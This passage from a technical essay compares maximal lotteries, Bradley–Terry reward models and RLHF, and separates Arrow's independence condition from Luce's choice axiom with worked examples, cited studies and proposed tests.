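Maximal lotteries handle exact clones well. Clones are alternatives that everyone ranks next to each other, even if they aren't identical. If developers add a copy of G to the cycle, R and B keep one third each, and G and its copy share the remaining third. Under Bradley–Terry, the copy would break the tie between R and B.

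The lottery also solves the earlier typo problem. A beats both versions of B by majority vote, so the lottery always picks A.

Brandl and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies two kinds of consistency. The first requires that if two separate groups would choose the same lottery, the combined group must be able to choose it too. The second requires that when a response has clones, the rule must divide the response's probability among the clones as it would if they were the only alternatives, without changing the probabilities of other responses. No rule without lotteries can meet both requirements. Their proof used shares of a population, and in 2026 Brandl and Brandt extended the result to finite numbers of voters.

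Halpern and colleagues report that adding an approximate clone can change the maximal lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. Developers then add A′, a near-copy of A. Small differences in wording lead 51% to prefer B to A′, and 51% to prefer A′ to A. The three responses now form a cycle with equal margins, so B's probability jumps from zero to one third. Replacing 51% with 50.1% gives the same result.

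Procaccia and colleagues note that a training method robust to approximate clones must also be robust to exact ones. The reverse is not true, since maximal lotteries are robust to exact clones but not to approximate ones. However, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that adding copies of a response leaves the probabilities of all other responses unchanged if the copies do no better than the original against any response and do not beat the original itself. This guarantee does not cover A′, because most people prefer A′ to A.

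### Close votes and changing populations

Munos and colleagues argue that their method responds more smoothly than RLHF to changes in the population. In their example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three responses. When the types are almost equally common, RLHF without a penalty always gives one response, and a slight change in the types' shares makes it switch to another. The maximal lottery still gives each response with a probability close to one third.

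That example has large margins, but both methods favor the majority's choice every time even when the majority is small. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, between two responses, they switch completely from one to the other when support for a response moves from just below 50% to just above it.

When votes within a cycle are close, the model can give a response less often after some people move it up their rankings. Suppose 51% of people prefer R to B, 51% prefer B to G and 51% prefer G to R, so each response has a probability of one third. If support for R over B then rises to 54%, the margin between them quadruples from 2 to 8 percentage points. This raises G's probability to 67% and lowers R's to 17%. Kim and colleagues list this failure, a violation of monotonicity, among the drawbacks of maximal lotteries.

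Random dictatorship avoids the problem and represents each group in proportion to its size. But Kim and colleagues note that developers cannot reproduce it from pairwise shares alone, because populations with different favourites can have identical shares on every pair. They instead estimate which group sizes are compatible with the data and choose response probabilities that reflect those sizes. Their method satisfies monotonicity and guarantees each group some representation, but it does not always select a Condorcet winner.

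Khalaf and colleagues study changes in the mix of users, and their alternatives are language models instead of responses. In one example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3 and model 1 to model 3. Spanish-speaking users agree on the first two pairs but prefer model 3 to model 1. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If 51% of the users speak English, the lottery always picks model 1. If 49% do, it picks models 1 and 3 with probability 49.5% each and model 2 with probability 1%.

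They propose robust lotteries, which maximize the lowest win rate across a range of possible populations. On votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare language models, the ordinary maximal lottery selected only Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers divided the votes by language, the robust lottery mixed that model with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4 and had a higher win rate in the worst-served language group.

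Despite this sensitivity, maximal lotteries offer a strong worst-case guarantee about average reward. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues for annotators who each follow a Bradley–Terry model and make one anonymous comparison. Each annotator's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably they choose the response with the higher reward. The result bounds distortion, the factor by which the best possible average reward could exceed what a method achieves. For large η, maximal lotteries have a distortion of at most about η/2, and no other method using the same data can guarantee less. For RLHF without a penalty, the worst case is at least about η. NLHF keeps its optimal guarantee when developers add the penalty, compared with models that stay equally close to the original.

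## Which claims about reward models mix up the two conditions?

The clearest mix-up in research on reward models is to infer that a method violates Arrow's condition because its ranking changed when someone added an option. Other mistakes are easy to make because both conditions are called IIA, and the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's, but training a reward model with it violates Arrow's.

### What the two papers claim

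Xu and colleagues define IIA as Luce's constant-ratio rule and argue that the choice probabilities a reward model predicts satisfy it, although people's choices do not. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define IIA as a limit on how a group's choice between two options may depend on its members' other preferences, and they argue that RLHF violates it. Both claims are right, because Luce's axiom holds for one fitted model's predictions on different menus, while Arrow's condition fails when the same training procedure is applied to different preference profiles.

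Xu and colleagues object that reward models satisfy Luce's axiom, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that RLHF violates Arrow's condition. Fixing one problem need not fix the other. For example, developers could replace the softmax with a nested logit, so that "feline" takes its share from "cat" rather than "dog". But if the responses R, G and B are in separate nests, the nested logit treats them exactly as Bradley–Terry does, so annotators could still reverse the ranking of R and B by changing their opinions of G.

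### Two formulas for one example

Maura-Rivero and colleagues noticed the clash with Xu and colleagues. In an appendix, they correctly explain that different fields use "IIA" for very different properties, and they refer readers to Paramesh Ray's 1973 comparison. But they introduce a new confusion by describing the example of "dog", "cat" and "feline" with one formula and then giving a different formula as its formal version.

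The informal version compares "dog" with "cat" and "feline" together. If M is the menu with all three messages, it requires that

P(dog, {dog, cat}) / P(cat, {dog, cat}) = P(dog, M) / [P(cat, M) + P(feline, M)].

This is clone invariance: a copy may take probability from the original but not from anything else. The formal version is Luce's axiom, which compares "dog" with "cat" alone:

P(dog, {dog, cat}) / P(cat, {dog, cat}) = P(dog, M) / P(cat, M).

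Half the people in the example prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so the left-hand side is 1 in both formulas. The table shows the right-hand sides.

| | Cat lovers split between "cat" and "feline" | Softmax with equal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of "dog", "cat" and "feline" | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| "Dog" against "cat" and "feline" together | 1 | 1/2 |
| "Dog" against "cat" alone | 2 | 1 |
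| Clone invariance | Satisfied | Violated |
| Luce's axiom | Violated | Satisfied |

If people sometimes choose "dog", both formulas can hold only if nobody ever chooses "feline". Xu and colleagues used this example to contrast clone invariance, which describes how they expect people to choose, with Luce's axiom, which describes what a softmax predicts.

Just after stating Luce's axiom, Maura-Rivero and colleagues remark that "this property" is connected to composition consistency, which maximal lotteries satisfy. But composition consistency, the requirement on clones from the previous section, implies clone invariance, and Luce's axiom rules out clone invariance whenever the copy has some chance of being chosen.

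Maximal lotteries can violate Luce's axiom, though the remark could lead readers to think they come close to satisfying it. In the three-voter cycle, R, B and G each have a probability of one third. If developers add a copy of G and the two versions share that third equally, the ratio of R's probability to G's rises from 1 to 2, but Luce's axiom requires it to stay the same.

Composition consistency requires Luce's product rule only when the smaller menu is a set of clones. For example, the probability of choosing "cat" must equal the probability of choosing either "cat" or "feline", times the probability of choosing "cat" from those two alone. Luce's axiom requires the product rule for every smaller menu, including {dog, cat}. If cat lovers split evenly between "cat" and "feline", the rule for that menu gives "cat" a probability of 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, but its actual probability is 1/4.

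Elsewhere in their appendix, Maura-Rivero and colleagues call clone-consistency "a subcase of IIA". This fits their informal description of IIA, in which the presence or absence of a third option should not affect the ranking of two others. But their formal definition compares two profiles and never adds an option, so the claim does not fit it.

### Inferring Arrow's condition from the Bradley–Terry model

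Bradley–Terry assumes IIA in Luce's sense, which only limits how one set of choice probabilities varies across menus. It does not limit how the fitted scores change when the annotators change, so concluding from it that RLHF satisfies Arrow's condition would confuse the two conditions.

In the earlier example with five annotators, the first model ranks R above B. When the two annotators who prefer R to B move G to last place, a newly fitted model ranks B above R. The fitting procedure therefore violates Arrow's condition, even though both models satisfy Luce's axiom.

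*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) does not mix up the two conditions, although its terminology could lead readers to do so. It calls the model Bradley–Terry–Luce, partly after the author of the choice axiom, and marks it as failing "IIA/LIIA" in a table of voting axioms. The entry is correct for Arrow's condition. LIIA is a weaker, local version of that condition, and because the two share a column, the table does not show whether a method fails both.

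### Applying Arrow's theorem to Luce's axiom

Bradley–Terry assumes Luce's axiom, which is also called IIA, but Arrow's theorem is about Arrow's own independence condition. It would therefore also be a mistake to argue that RLHF must violate one of Arrow's other requirements because Bradley–Terry assumes IIA and Arrow proved IIA incompatible with them. When the reward model can give each response any score, training meets those four requirements and violates Arrow's independence condition.

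The conclusion can look right, because a reward model whose responses share parameters may violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues proved this for linear reward models, but without using Arrow's theorem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that their proof works directly from the loss, by showing that minimizing the loss ranks two nearly identical candidates in the wrong order.

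Linear models do not have to violate unanimity. Ge and colleagues' own method uses linear scores and always respects unanimity. An and colleagues list the method as failing IIA instead, as one would expect from Arrow's theorem.

An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, call impossibility results like Arrow's "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for RLHF. Elections have a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous variety of responses and changes as developers collect more data, which is a good reason for caution about applying these results to real training runs. But if the responses are fixed and annotators may rank them in any order, Arrow's theorem applies in full to any method that gives each response an unrestricted score.

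### Replacing the logistic model

A different model can help with violations of Luce's axiom, as the correlated probit model does. But by Arrow's theorem, any method that turns each profile into scores, respects unanimity and has no dictator must violate Arrow's condition, because scores always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties. It would therefore be another mistake to blame the logistic formula for that violation and expect a different formula to remove it.

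The two profiles of the five annotators can show this for particular losses. The exponential loss penalizes wrong predictions much more heavily than the logistic loss. The hinge loss stops penalizing a pair once the preferred response scores at least 1 higher than the other. A squared-error loss fits the gap between two scores to the share of people who prefer the first response, minus one half.

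| Loss | First profile | After two annotators move G to last place |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | R leads B by 0.31 | B leads R by 0.41 |
| Exponential | R leads B by 0.22 | B leads R by 0.20 |
| Hinge | R and B tie | B leads R by 1 |
| Squared error | R leads B by 0.07 | B leads R by 0.07 |

The order of R and B reverses under all four losses, although the sizes of the gaps are not comparable between losses. Nobody's preference between R and B has changed, so each loss violates Arrow's condition. With squared error, the scores are rescaled Borda scores, so the reversal does not depend on the logistic curve.

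An and colleagues also mark the logistic, exponential and hinge losses as failing IIA. They designed two new losses that imitate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual pairwise preferences. Both rules put a Condorcet winner first, so they would rank B first in both of these profiles, but they violate Arrow's condition in others. If majority preferences form a cycle, the Kemeny rule has to overrule at least one majority, and it overrules the smallest one it can. Whether R ranks above B can then depend on how many people prefer B to G.

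Methods that learn preferences without assigning scores to responses can avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by not requiring the group's preferences to form a ranking. Maximal lotteries do this, but they satisfy Arrow's condition only for the group's preferences between lotteries, not for the probability of each response.

### Blaming the rule for decoy effects

Suppose three of five annotators prefer response B to response A. Developers then show them a decoy that makes A look better, and two of the three switch, so A leads by four votes to one. Arrow's condition allows the group to change its ranking of A and B here because two people changed theirs, so the reversal does not show that majority voting violates the condition.

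Adding the decoy changes how the annotators choose between A and B, which violates Luce's axiom. Majority voting on pairs still satisfies Arrow's condition, no matter how easily a decoy can sway the voters.

Data that combine many people or prompts may violate Luce's axiom even when each person's choices on each prompt satisfy it. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that gives each language model one Bradley–Terry score. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers point out that these votes can test the product rule but not Luce's axiom, because testing the axiom requires menus of more than two answers.

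Bakshi and colleagues found in 1.8 million Arena votes that the product rule fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of the votes that were not ties, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. In general, votes between versions of the same model were as one-sided as Bradley–Terry would predict if the gap between the versions' scores were 37% larger. One explanation is that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, which makes the better one easier to identify. Another is that voters disagree about qualities that related models share. They could not distinguish between these explanations using the Arena votes.

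In one test of Luce's axiom, four language models chose between answers to 200 prompts. The third answer on a menu came either from a sibling of one of the models that wrote the other two answers or from an unrelated model of similar strength. With all the prompts combined, the sibling's answer took choices mainly from the related model's answer, which raised the odds of choosing the remaining answer over the related model's by about 11%. Within individual prompts, the increase averaged only about 3%, and the data were also consistent with no effect.

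Much of the violation may therefore come from combining prompts. Related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so adding one draws choices away from the other mostly on prompts where both are strong. This can change the overall odds even if the choices on each prompt obey Luce's axiom, just as a group's combined choices can violate the axiom even if each person obeys it. However, two of the four judges showed a clear effect within prompts.

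These results don't show whether the leaderboard satisfies Arrow's condition. The ranking also changed little when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for family relationships in the main data set, with no model moving more than three places.

### Adding an option

The colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues infers an Arrow violation from a change of menu. Their RLHF model switched from B to R when they added G, and they concluded that RLHF violates IIA. Their lottery-based method chose B both times, so they also concluded that maximal lottery methods satisfy IIA. But that test could not have revealed a violation, because the preferences in it contained no cycle or tie.

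Changing the menu can change a ranking without violating the menu form of Arrow's condition. This can happen when a club recounts rank-order points after a candidate withdraws, or when developers train a new reward model for each menu.

The switch shows an Arrow violation only when combined with the earlier result that, for Borda scores, adding G affects the order of R and B just as moving G up from last place in some people's rankings would. Because of that result, Maura-Rivero and colleagues are right about RLHF even though their experiment does not test their own definition.

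The same ambiguity affects research on leaderboards. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses "irrelevant alternatives" both for votes on pairs that don't include a given model and for adding or removing other models. Changing the votes for a fixed list of models is relevant to Arrow's condition, but changing the list is a different test.

### Four tests for claims about IIA

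To find out what a claim about IIA means and whether it is true, researchers can change one thing at a time and see whether the result for R and B changes.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a different result for R and B shows |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions about G | The menu, the sampling and everyone's ranking of R and B | The method violates Arrow's condition |
| The menu | The people and their tastes | If the ratio of choice probabilities changes, the choices violate Luce's axiom |
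| A clone of B joins the menu | Everyone's ranking of the original responses | The method or the choices depend on the number of copies |
| How often each pair is compared | The menu and all opinions | The ranking depends on how developers collect the data |

To test the effect of changing opinions about a third response, researchers should train the method on both profiles with the same number of comparisons for each pair. They should repeat the training several times, because chance can decide a close result. They should check the order of R and B, not just which response wins. If everyone comes to love G, G should win, but that result doesn't show how the group ranks R and B.

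If R and B switch order, the method violates Arrow's condition. If they keep their order, the method may still violate it in another profile, so the test should include profiles with majority cycles. If the method produces a ranking, a change only in the size of the gap between R and B does not violate the condition. If it produces a lottery, a change in their relative probabilities violates a probabilistic version of the condition, which requires those relative probabilities to depend only on how people rank the two.

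Changing the menu can test a population of annotators, a fitted reward model, or a whole training procedure. If some annotators choose from {R, B} and similar annotators choose from {R, B, G}, a change in the ratio of R to B shows that the population violates Luce's axiom. A fitted reward model with a softmax always satisfies the axiom, because its scores do not depend on the menu. If developers train a new model for each menu, a change in the ratio shows that the whole procedure violates the axiom, even though each model satisfies it.

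Real violations may be small. Bakshi and colleagues collected 138,400 judgments, and their estimate of an 11% change in the odds still had a range of about 5% to 17%. They compared menus of the same size, varied the order of the answers and matched the third answers for strength. Without such precautions, a judge that sometimes picks an answer because of its position could appear to violate the axiom.

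Adding a clone distinguishes the two formulas in the appendix by Maura-Rivero and colleagues. Suppose the messages "dog" and "cat" each get half the choices, and "feline" is then added. If "dog" keeps its half and "feline" takes some of cat's share, the choices satisfy clone invariance but violate Luce's axiom. If all three messages get a third, the choices satisfy Luce's axiom but violate clone invariance. If "dog" gets 40% and the other two get 30% each, the choices violate both.

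Researchers can test a training method by adding the clone to the data and training again. If R and B trade places, the method is not robust to clones. Testing both an exact copy and a slightly worse one is useful because the results can differ. Maximal lotteries, for example, are robust to exact copies. But if B narrowly beats R, adding a near-copy of R that narrowly beats B and narrowly loses to R can change the lottery drastically. Neither test shows whether the method satisfies Arrow's condition, because adding a copy changes the menu.

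A reward model's ranking depends on how often developers compare each pair, as well as on the annotators' preferences. In the first profile of the five annotators, R leads B when developers compare every pair equally often. If they compare R with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with G, B overtakes R. The menu and the annotators' opinions stay the same, so this reversal violates neither Arrow's condition nor Luce's axiom.

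Other properties depend on how developers collect and weight the data. An and Du note that whether direct preference optimization respects unanimity or favours a Condorcet winner generally depends on the sampling. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy reweighted the Bradley–Terry loss so that it respects unanimity and agrees with a consistent majority ranking. Doubling a comparison's weight in the loss has the same effect as collecting it twice. Dong and colleagues also cite Xiao and colleagues' result that RLHF agrees with such a majority ranking if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

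Anyone who claims that a training method satisfies or violates Arrow's condition therefore has to specify how developers sample the comparisons. If opinions about G and the mix of comparisons change at the same time, and the ranking of R and B reverses, researchers cannot tell which change caused the reversal.
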